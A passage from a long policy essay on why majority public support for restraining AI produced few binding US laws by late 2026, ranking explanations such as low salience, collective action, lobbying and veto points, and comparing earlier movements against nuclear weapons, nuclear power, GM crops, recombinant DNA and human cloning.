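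The president can then sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Hashim's numbers, an override would require at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to vote against President Trump. Hashim thinks the defeat could persuade Trump to sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, but admits that nothing is certain with this president.

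He expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing, and government approval for the most powerful models. An approval requirement would restrain developers, since officials could refuse permission. It would go well beyond the FRONTIER Act, the bill by Obernolte and Trahan that would make large developers publish safety frameworks. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan released a new version in November that adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement and sets a federal minimum for AI rules, which would let states set stricter ones. The earlier version would have preempted stricter state rules.

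A few members will want to go further. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, called in October for a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. But most Democrats did not campaign on that, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that the party will divide. It argues that the AI policies Democrats pass will have to make a difference to voters' daily lives before 2028. That gives Democrats a reason to start with electricity bills and jobs, which voters notice sooner than a limit on training. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the webinar that he did not think a national ban on data centers was a good idea, because some places want the economic development.

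The new majority can do some things without the president. Its committees can summon AI executives and demand documents, as Casar promised before the election. The majority can also refuse to pass another version of the proposed ban on state AI laws. That would leave California and other states free to write stricter rules, unless the administration persuaded a court to strike them down.

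## Why majority support has produced little binding law

Majorities of Americans have favored slowing or regulating AI since 2023, yet by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Political scientists have several theories of why governments disregard majorities, and most partly fit AI. A good explanation also has to account for the successes. The same public won laws on children's chatbots and stopped billions of dollars' worth of data centers, so the AI industry doesn't always get its way.

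### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues that companies have the most influence over rules that few voters notice. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book on what he calls quiet politics, Culpepper (2012) writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." When politicians expect no reward or punishment from voters, they settle the details in private with people who know the subject, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that even handing a question to experts tends to help business, because firms appoint many of them. Press coverage can change this by making politicians think that voters are watching.

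If he is right, AI companies should win arguments over the wording of frontier rules and lose on subjects that people discuss at home. New York's RAISE Act fits this prediction well. Legislators voted openly for a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and Governor Hochul removed it in private negotiations. The Nation (2025) quoted a report that her replacement text used language favored by technology interests that had recently held fundraisers for her.

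Attention can also rescue a bill. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, dropped a broad bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from industry and the White House. He then defeated a state senator whom Leading the Future supported and now plans to revive it, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*.

September 2026 is harder to explain, because AI dominated the news for weeks and Congress still passed nothing. Culpepper could reply, probably correctly, that voters were following the news about AI but not any particular bill. But if every failure counts as proof that salience was too low, no evidence could refute the theory. Salience is also hard to measure. Very few Americans called data centers the country's most important issue in the autumn, yet voters in towns with a proposed data center turned out to stop it.

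### Who has enough at stake to organize

The economist Mancur Olson offered another reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who would all gain from a law often fail to campaign for it, because each benefits whether or not they help. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can organize much more easily.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $2 billion and be worth $60 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $15 billion and the developers would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 10 percentage points. That is worth $200 million to each developer, so one developer could profitably fund the whole campaign alone. An adult who gives up $100 in wages to protest, and so raises the chance of passing the rule by one in a million, has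 an expected gain of six thousandths of a cent. If every adult gave ten cents, they would have $25 million and could outspend the developer, but each does better by letting the others pay.

The danger of extinction barely changes this for a purely self-interested person. Someone who values their own life at $10 million, and thinks the rule would lower their risk of dying by one percentage point, would still gain only ten cents from the same protest. People who march for a pause must therefore have other motives, such as duty or concern for their children.

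Olson's theory explains both kinds of success. A data center may cost the people next door thousands of dollars each, and a few hundred signatures can put it on a local ballot, so one person's effort matters. A parent whose child has died after using a chatbot has an overwhelming reason to campaign. The theory fits the midterms less well, because groups that favored regulation outspent industry groups, but much of the pro-regulation money came from Anthropic and people who work in AI, who also have unusually large stakes.

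### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies can also pay lobbyists to persuade officials between elections. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists that quarter, about one for every two members of Congress.

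AI developers' lobbying spending has grown quickly from a lower level. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, up 23% from the first (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). In the third quarter, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount, nearly $6 million in total (24 Orë, *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington*, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

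These sums are a poor measure of opposition to restraint. A company's total covers everything it lobbies on, which for Meta includes social media, and some of the money supports regulation. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it lobbied on subjects including AI safety standards and limits on chip exports, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

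Heavy spending does not prove influence either, since companies spend more when they feel threatened. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the third-quarter rise in spending to criticism from both parties and the prospect of regulation. A year earlier, the Senate voted 99–1 against the proposed ban on state AI laws "despite months of lobbying", according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

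### Whether policy follows the rich

The best-known evidence that American policy ignores ordinary people is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median and 90th percentile of income, and recorded which side the main interest groups took.

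Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people predicted policy quite well when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they also included the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and usually get what they want only when the affluent want it too.

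Critics doubt that anyone can separate the influence of middle-income and affluent people so cleanly. Bashir (2015) points out that the two groups' preferences were correlated at 0.78, even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. He simulated data in which middle-income people had a real effect of about 0.4, and the method still estimated it as near zero in more than a fifth of the trials. Gilens and Page's full model also explained less than 10% of the variation in outcomes.

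Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the rich win* that the rich and the middle class agreed more than 90% of the time, and that the rich won only 53% of their disagreements. According to Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, even where the two groups' support differs, policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class.

If affluent people decided AI policy, there would probably be more regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. Support for regulating AI rose with income and education. People with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but favored government control over company self-regulation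 more strongly.

Organized business is therefore a more likely cause than rich people in general. Technology companies opposed California's SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and governors removed the limits both times. But the industry has been much more successful at weakening new rules than at ending the states' power to make them.

### Places where a bill can die

A veto point is any stage at which someone can stop a bill. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy changes less when more people have to agree to it and when their views are further apart. The United States has many veto points, including committees, two chambers, the Senate's 60-vote requirement and the president's veto. In June 2026, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reported that both parties thought Congress should set more rules for AI, but efforts to pass them had stalled.

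If veto points explain why majority support has produced little binding law, they should also block the industry's bills, and public movements should make more progress where fewer officials have to agree. Both have happened. The proposed ban on state AI laws passed the House but failed in the Senate. A county board can reject a data center with a single vote, a governor can suspend permits by order, and residents can bypass their council with a citizens' initiative.

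Europe's record fits poorly with the explanation that veto points prevent binding law. A British government with a majority in Parliament faces few veto points, but it has not passed its promised AI bill. The European Union needs the agreement of its Parliament and most of its member governments, yet it passed the AI Act. Veto points also stop a bill only when someone is willing to use them. The Take It Down Act got through every stage of the American process because almost nobody wanted to defend fake nude pictures of teenagers.

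### Distrust of both parties

Politicians may expect little reward for acting on AI when people trust neither party to handle it. Labow reported that 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI in the September AP-NORC poll. People who distrust government might also hesitate to give it new powers. Culpepper described a related experiment to Gultasli in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*. Reading an article about a rigged economy raised support for redistribution in every country he studied except the United States, where readers agreed that the economy was rigged but did not trust the state to fix it.

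Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship between trust in government and support for AI regulation, and their American respondents preferred government control to self-regulation. Distrust could still weaken politicians' incentive to regulate, but neither party is closely identified with the issue, so whichever acts first has an opportunity.

Party control affects whether a state passes AI laws more than public distrust does. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cites a June 2025 Pew poll in which Democrats and Republicans were almost equally concerned about AI. Yet *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Dawson, Desouza and Picavet, 2026) reports that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states have led in passing AI laws, while conservative states have been much less active.

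### The argument about China

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that America would lose its edge if it halted AI development. Washington and Beijing, like rival companies, may each refuse to stop first. According to Gage, the investors behind Leading the Future also hold a core belief that regulation helps China.

The argument is strong against a pause by one country, but much weaker against audits or incident reports, which take a developer little time. The polling is also less favorable to the industry than its supporters suggest. In a June 2025 poll by Morning Consult and TechNet, a technology industry group, most Americans thought a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to compete with China. But most also supported a national AI standard, Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) reported.

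Some critics think competition with China is more an excuse than a reason for opposing regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* accuses AI companies of fickleness, since they professed firm support for regulation in 2023, when China was already a competitor.

Fear of China matters most in Washington, where it helps to explain why a pause has so few supporters in Congress. State and local officials answer to voters for water and electricity rather than for the balance of power with Beijing. Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections in Texas, even though fewer data centers would mean less computing power for American developers.

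A treaty would meet the objection, but the public is not demanding one in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, Americans had no clear preference between international and national regulation of AI, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

### Agreement on what to stop

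Opponents of the AI industry include parents, unions, people worried about extinction and neighbors of data centers. They can agree to reject something without agreeing on what should replace it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the two defeats in 2025 of the ban on state AI laws to a coalition that ranged from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. Leicht, a critic of campaigns to make AI a mass political issue, argues in *Seductive Salience* that there is "little alignment on what to ask for" once the question becomes what Congress should do.

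The critics disagree even about which subject to raise first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, argues that extinction is the least effective opening and that people act on harms that are concrete and close to them.

Campaigns with a single clear demand have done better because their supporters don't have to agree about other AI issues. People can support a ballot measure against a data center, for example, whatever they think about superintelligence. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* argues that children's safety has a further advantage, because no politician wants to enter an election year having voted against it.

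The limits in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act disappeared because the two governors objected. Supporters had agreed on the text of each bill and each legislature had passed its own, so disagreement among supporters can't explain the outcome.

### Writing an enforceable limit

Anyone can see whether a developer has built a data center, and a regulator can test a chatbot by talking to it. But a limit on frontier AI has to rely on a stand-in for danger, such as training computation, and experts disagree about where to set it. The threshold in SB 1047, for example, was a hundred times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A government can block sales of a foreign model within its borders, but it can't inspect a training run in another country without that country's consent.

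Leicht thinks frontier rules and treaties need so much precision that a popular campaign is likely to produce bad ones. A heavy-handed law might lead companies to use their strongest models internally without releasing them, which would leave the public with less influence. The RAISE Act's original limit had this weakness because it banned risky releases but not risky training.

A pause or a ban on superintelligence is hard to write into law, but that doesn't justify dropping simpler requirements. Legislators had already drafted provisions for outside audits, and courts regularly decide whether a product is unreasonably dangerous. Those provisions failed because someone with power opposed them.

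### Whether the delay is normal

The first major polls on an AI pause date from 2023, and three years may be too soon to expect a law. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposals that Gilens and Page studied, about a third, became policy within four years. Bashir found that even when at least 80% of middle-income people favored a change, it happened 47% of the time. Support for a pause was below 80%, and by the same four-year limit, nobody could count it as a failure until 2027.

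Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) compared changes in American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. Policy often moved in the same direction as opinion, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. The rise in concern about AI in 2023 was large and has lasted, so the missing condition is salience.

Policy change can be sudden when it comes. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described American policy in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) as long periods of stability interrupted by bursts of change. Culpepper told Gultasli that about 200 proposed food hygiene laws failed between 1880 and 1900. Upton Sinclair's novel about the meatpacking industry, *The Jungle*, then caused a scandal, and federal regulation followed in 1906. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* cites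 Tom Wheeler's 2023 prediction that rapid innovation and concentrated wealth would bring similar demands for oversight of technology.

Culpepper and Taeku Lee of Harvard used surveys of nearly 70,000 people in six countries to study when corporate scandals lead to new laws. They told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that reading real news about a scandal generally made people more supportive of regulation. Lee was surprised that stories focused on victims moved opinion no more than stories about what the company had done. If the same is true of AI, bereaved parents may have succeeded less by changing public opinion than by making it embarrassing for legislators to refuse them.

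Public anger works best when a bill is already moving. In 2010, Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs about emails in which its staff disparaged investments the bank was selling to clients. Republicans, who had been blocking the Dodd–Frank financial reform bill, dropped their resistance within days. Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 came while the European Parliament was debating a privacy law, which became much tougher. The United States had no privacy bill ready. Officials later produced one that companies had helped weaken, and it failed.

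Some of these conditions were present in the autumn of 2026. People in both parties were already worried, and the companies responsible for the break-ins were easy to name. But the leading House bill was still in dispute, and lawmakers were about to leave Washington to campaign. Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" could also divide opinion by party. Opinion had split that way after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, when conservative media blamed its founder's morals and liberal media blamed weak regulation.

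So far, the 2026 effort to restrain AI resembles the failed American privacy effort more than the one that produced Dodd–Frank, though the new Congress could change that. Even if a law passes, it might later be weakened. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd–Frank. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

### Whether legislators should discount the polls

Some people think legislators are right to be slow, because poll respondents have not considered what society would lose by restraining AI. Reason argues that strict liability for developers would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins in hours instead of years and can make early drug discovery much cheaper. Leicht argues on democratic grounds that elected officials have some right to work out a solution during their terms and let voters judge the result.

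Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether public support persists when people face a trade-off. They showed people pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, each putting either safety or innovation first. Across the seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often, and the preference in the United States was among the strongest. Proposals favoring innovation still won about 44% of the time. Giving up "innovation" is also a vaguer sacrifice than waiting longer for a cure, and none of the proposals concerned training frontier models. Legislators can reasonably doubt how firmly voters support a particular limit on development, though they have much less reason to doubt that voters want rules.

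Voters' failure to weigh costs also doesn't explain which demands succeeded. Legislators passed chatbot rules even though few voters can have calculated what the rules would cost. In the data center campaigns, supporters of the centers warned residents that they would lose jobs and tax revenue, but most of those who voted still chose limits.

### How the explanations rank

Low public salience ranks first among the explanations because it accounts both for the removal of limits from frontier AI rules in private and for companies' defeats when voters were paying attention. Olson's theory of collective action is a close second and explains which groups pay attention. Veto points rank third because they explain why both sides failed in Congress, though they don't explain the outcome in Britain. The influence of organized business ranks lower because it depends on the other conditions, and companies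 have lost many public fights despite having the same lobbyists. The ranking omits normal delay because it can't explain why some laws came so much sooner than others.

| Rank | Explanation | Failure it explains best | Children's safety and data centers | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low salience | Hochul's removal of limits from the RAISE Act | Voters were paying attention | No federal law after the September alarm |
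| 2 | Diffuse benefits, concentrated costs | Few people campaign for a pause | Parents and neighbors had a lot at stake | Supporters of regulation outspent the industry in the midterms |
| 3 | Veto points | Congress passed neither frontier limits nor the ban on state AI laws | Local votes bypassed Congress, and few legislators opposed protecting children | Britain's missing bill |
| 4 | Organized business | Newsom's veto of SB 1047 | Poor fit, since companies often lost | The Senate's 99–1 vote |
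| 5 | Disagreement among critics | No agreed federal bill | Each campaign had a clear demand | Two legislatures passed limits on frontier models |
| 6 | Difficulty of writing a limit | No ban on superintelligence | Officials can inspect a building or a chatbot | Audit requirements that legislators had already drafted |
| 7 | Competition with China | No American pause | Fits chatbot rules but not data center limits | Abbott's halt to grid connections in Texas |
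| 8 | Distrust of both parties | Weak incentives for either party to act | May have encouraged direct local votes | Support for AI rules doesn't depend on trust in government |

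## What earlier movements against technologies achieved

Organized opposition to frontier AI is only a few years old, so its record is too short to show whether restraint requires popular pressure. The history of older technologies offers more evidence. Mass movements campaigned against nuclear weapons, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops. Scientists and officials wrote the first rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s and banned human cloning in many countries after 1997, without a mass movement behind them. All five technologies ended up with some limits, so popular pressure is not always necessary, though the limits differ greatly in strength.

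### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 the American defense researcher Randall Forsberg urged peace groups to demand that both the United States and the Soviet Union stop building nuclear weapons. The groups wanted the United States to stop whether or not the Soviet Union did. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with a demand that applied to both countries. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980 and proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

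Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg planned to win over peace organizations first, then large interest groups and the wider public, before entering electoral politics. Activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait, and collected more than 12,000 signatures to put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that Ronald Reagan carried 33 of the 62 towns in that day's presidential election, and that 30 of those 33 also backed the freeze.

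The Reagan administration did much to help the freeze movement grow by raising military spending sharply and talking about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. The National Academies listed those statements among the reasons the campaign spread rapidly, along with the proposal's "simple, direct language". On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York's Central Park, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That fall, about a third of the US electorate had the chance to vote on freeze measures, which were on the ballot in ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties. The measures failed only in Arizona and three localities.

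The measures only urged the government to seek a freeze, so the votes had no legal power to stop a missile. The data center measures of November 2026 reached far fewer voters, but most of those measures had legal force.

Polls in 1983 found that an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it, slightly more support than Data for Progress found for the Sanders–Casar bill. Some of that support was shallow. In a 1982 *Newsweek* poll that Maar cites, 60% favored a freeze, but 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. The two movements differ much more in how many people took part. Even by the highest estimate, PauseAI's biggest march drew about a thousandth of the Central Park crowd.

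### What followed in Congress and the White House

The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described it as non-binding and largely symbolic. Reagan's supporters had added a condition that any freeze would lapse unless the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on reductions within a set time. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), the president called the final text "greatly improved" but declined to support it. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected a similar resolution.

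Twenty days after its freeze vote, the House voted 239–186 to release money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. The Senate agreed the next day by 59–39, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 114*. The House has 435 members, so at least about 80 must have voted for both the missile and the freeze resolution, which let them side with a popular movement without giving up a weapon.

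The movement and its allies did better when they went after budgets. In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for immediate production of the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history. The refusal lasted only months, but according to *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022), a separate five-year campaign helped cut the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50, and Congress eventually cut off money for nuclear tests. A president can ignore a resolution but needs money from Congress to buy missiles. Campaigners against frontier AI mostly lack this lever because private investors and customers fund the technology.

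In April 1982, only a month after senators announced their freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." White House memos show that the freeze worried his staff. In one, quoted by Maar, the national security adviser wrote that it might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Officials organized speaking tours against the freeze, and Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it, though the FBI found that Moscow did not control the movement. According to *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011), aides also hoped to divide Catholic supporters of the freeze by emphasizing abortion. In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Maar argues that it took away the campaign's momentum by offering frightened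 people another way to escape the nuclear threat.

In November 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option", under which the United States would not deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. According to History News Network, a State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from "your banners". Peterson writes that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the offer, expected Moscow to refuse and wanted a propaganda victory. Six years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated these missiles.

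### How historians divide

Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for that treaty and the reductions that followed. He points out that Gorbachev often met Western activists and acknowledged their influence on his thinking. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes a conservative organizer's complaint that the peace movement "has co-opted the administration", though he thinks this was an exaggeration. Cortright, who led a disarmament group in the 1980s, also believes citizens pushed Reagan toward arms control.

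Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. He argues that the arms buildup continued and that the campaign had lost its force before Reagan won reelection in 1984. He also notes that former members of the movement wrote much of its history. Other scholars, whose work Maar criticizes, emphasize Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons. His wish was sincere and long-standing. In 1945, when he was an actor, he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons.

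The evidence for the movement's influence is strongest in Reagan's first term, when memos and the timing of events connect public pressure to a change of tone. It is weaker for the treaties, which came after the protests had shrunk and the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted an agreement. Wittner, who wrote that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, also counts halts that came as the Soviet Union was falling apart. In the fall of 1983, Reagan responded to the pressure with an idea far more radical than a freeze, telling his secretary of state that if arms control "remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

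A large majority, a huge march and a run of election victories didn't produce the freeze people had asked for, though they probably made later agreements easier to reach.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Opponents of nuclear power had an easier target, because each reactor needed a site, a license and years of construction. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in West Germany, and the utility never built it. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and their parliament then banned nuclear power. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Fifty years later the country still has no permanent disposal site, so the condition has worked much like a ban. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would similarly make new data centers wait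 for an AI safety law.

Protest was only part of the reason for nuclear power's decline. American utilities canceled many reactors because costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. France built more than 50 reactors despite large protests, because its centralized government and state-owned utility gave opponents few ways to intervene. Accidents also mattered. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, then decided to close them all after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Both countries already had organized opponents when the accidents happened. PauseAI UK hopes to be similarly organized if there is a serious AI accident.

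The German case also shows what movements can get wrong. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal, whose air pollution causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

Europeans turned against GM crops even though there was no confirmed case of anyone falling ill from eating an approved one. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American GM soybeans began to arrive that autumn, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary ones. Environmental groups campaigned against them, and by 1999 British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. A few supermarket chains controlled most of the market, and shoppers had little to lose because the crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

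Governments followed, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay, and the World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then the EU had replaced it with strict approval and labeling requirements. Since 2015 member countries have also been able to ban growing GM crops, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory.

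The movement kept GM crops out of most European fields but did not stop their development. Farmers in North and South America went on planting them, and Europe imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed. A campaign that kept a frontier model off the European market could end the same way, with the developer still training it and selling it elsewhere.

### Genetic engineering and human cloning

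In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Their request seems to have worked, unlike the 2023 letter that asked for a pause on AI. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded.

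The signers could stop the work because they and their colleagues were doing it. Few laboratories could do it, most of them depended on public money, and nobody was yet selling a product. A delay of several months did them little harm. The public got involved only afterward, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and let a panel of residents review it. From the late 1970s, officials relaxed the national guidelines as the experiments proved safer than scientists had feared.

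Asilomar did much less to prevent deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union had signed a 1972 treaty against biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviets went on to use genetic engineering in a large secret weapons program.

Officials acted even faster on human cloning. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. European countries opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain passed a ban in 2001. Most people disapproved of human cloning, but governments acted without a mass movement.

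The US Congress never passed a ban on human cloning. Hardly any members defended cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether a law should also forbid cloning embryos for research, much as critics of AI disagree about what to stop. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child. Restraint has been easy because cloning a person would be dangerous and have little commercial value.

### What research on protest finds

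Activists often cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that no government had withstood a movement once 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event. That is about 12 million people in the United States and 2.4 million in Britain. Even the Central Park rally involved only about 0.4% of Americans.

*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as a summary of past movements and "a tendency, rather than a law". A movement in Bahrain failed after 2011 even though more than 6% of the population had joined, and most successful movements never reached 3.5%. Organization and leadership may matter as much as numbers, and usually come before them. In an overview by the Commons Library, Chenoweth adds that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately aim for the threshold. A crowd of that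 size used to be a sign of long preparation, but organizers can now gather one through social media without it. *We Need People Power to Address a World in Peril* (Merriman, 2023) reports that the success rate of nonviolent movements of this kind fell from 65% in the 1990s to 34% in the 2010s.

The original data cover 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Matthews (2020) criticizes Extinction Rebellion for applying the result to climate policy in democracies, and Chenoweth has warned that it may not apply to reform movements.

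A dictator's government can fall within days if enough soldiers and officials refuse orders, perhaps because their relatives are in the crowd. Restraining AI requires a government to write a law, inspect data centers and enforce the rules for years. An elected government can also wait for the crowd to go home and tell people to vote, while the data centers keep running. Protesters also have no leverage over developers in other countries. The closest equivalent to soldiers changing sides would be AI researchers refusing to work, which may be why Coxon's resignation had more effect than any march.

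Research on protests in democracies is more relevant, and it has found modest effects. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) studied 14 waves of American protest from 2017 to 2022. It compared opinion, voting and legislation before and after each wave began, and between places with more and fewer protests. The protests caused a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on anything else. The exception was the wave after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Those protests increased legislative activity on racial issues and support for the Democrats.

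Studies of particular issues are somewhat more encouraging. Gillion found in *The Political Power of Protest* that civil rights protests from the 1960s to the 1990s had a small but detectable effect on members of Congress. *Protest and State Policy Agendas* found that after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, states with more marches for gun control were more likely to advance and pass gun control laws. Merriman cites a study that found emissions fell in American states where environmental protest increased. These results can't fully separate the effect of a protest from that of the public mood that produced it, but they suggest that the modest claim that pressure helps is more plausible where legislators can act on a specific demand.

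Popular tactics can also be ineffective. In the 1980s American students built imitation shantytowns on campus to press their colleges to sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The tactic spread quickly because it attracted attention, but a study that Matthews describes found that colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than those without them. AI groups that judge a protest by its press coverage could likewise adopt tactics that don't work.

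### Which conditions AI shares

| Feature | Nuclear freeze | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for research | As a slogan, but not yet as a law |
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Major accidents | None confirmed | None | Failed animal clones | Break-ins and harm to users, but no disaster |
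| Few producers | Two main governments | Yes | Few seed companies | Few laboratories at first | Yes | Yes, but more are catching up |
| Verifiable limits | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Only partly | Only partly | For buildings, but not yet for training |
| Commercial value | Low outside the arms industry | High | High for farmers, low for shoppers | Low at first | Low | Very high |
| Rival states | Yes | Rarely an obstacle | Trade disputes | A secret Soviet program | Rarely an obstacle | Yes |
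| Result | No freeze, but later treaties | Bans in some countries | Little cultivation | A pause, then rules | Bans in many countries | No binding limit on training in the US |

Movements to restrain AI face the hardest problems that the nuclear freeze movement faced, a rivalry between two powerful states and a catastrophe that most people have to imagine. AI also has a commercial value that warheads never had, which makes Asilomar a poor guide too. Many AI researchers are worried, as the scientists at Asilomar were, but they work for companies with investors and customers, and a pause of a few months could cost those companies billions of dollars. Data centers are more like nuclear reactors, because opponents can block them locally.

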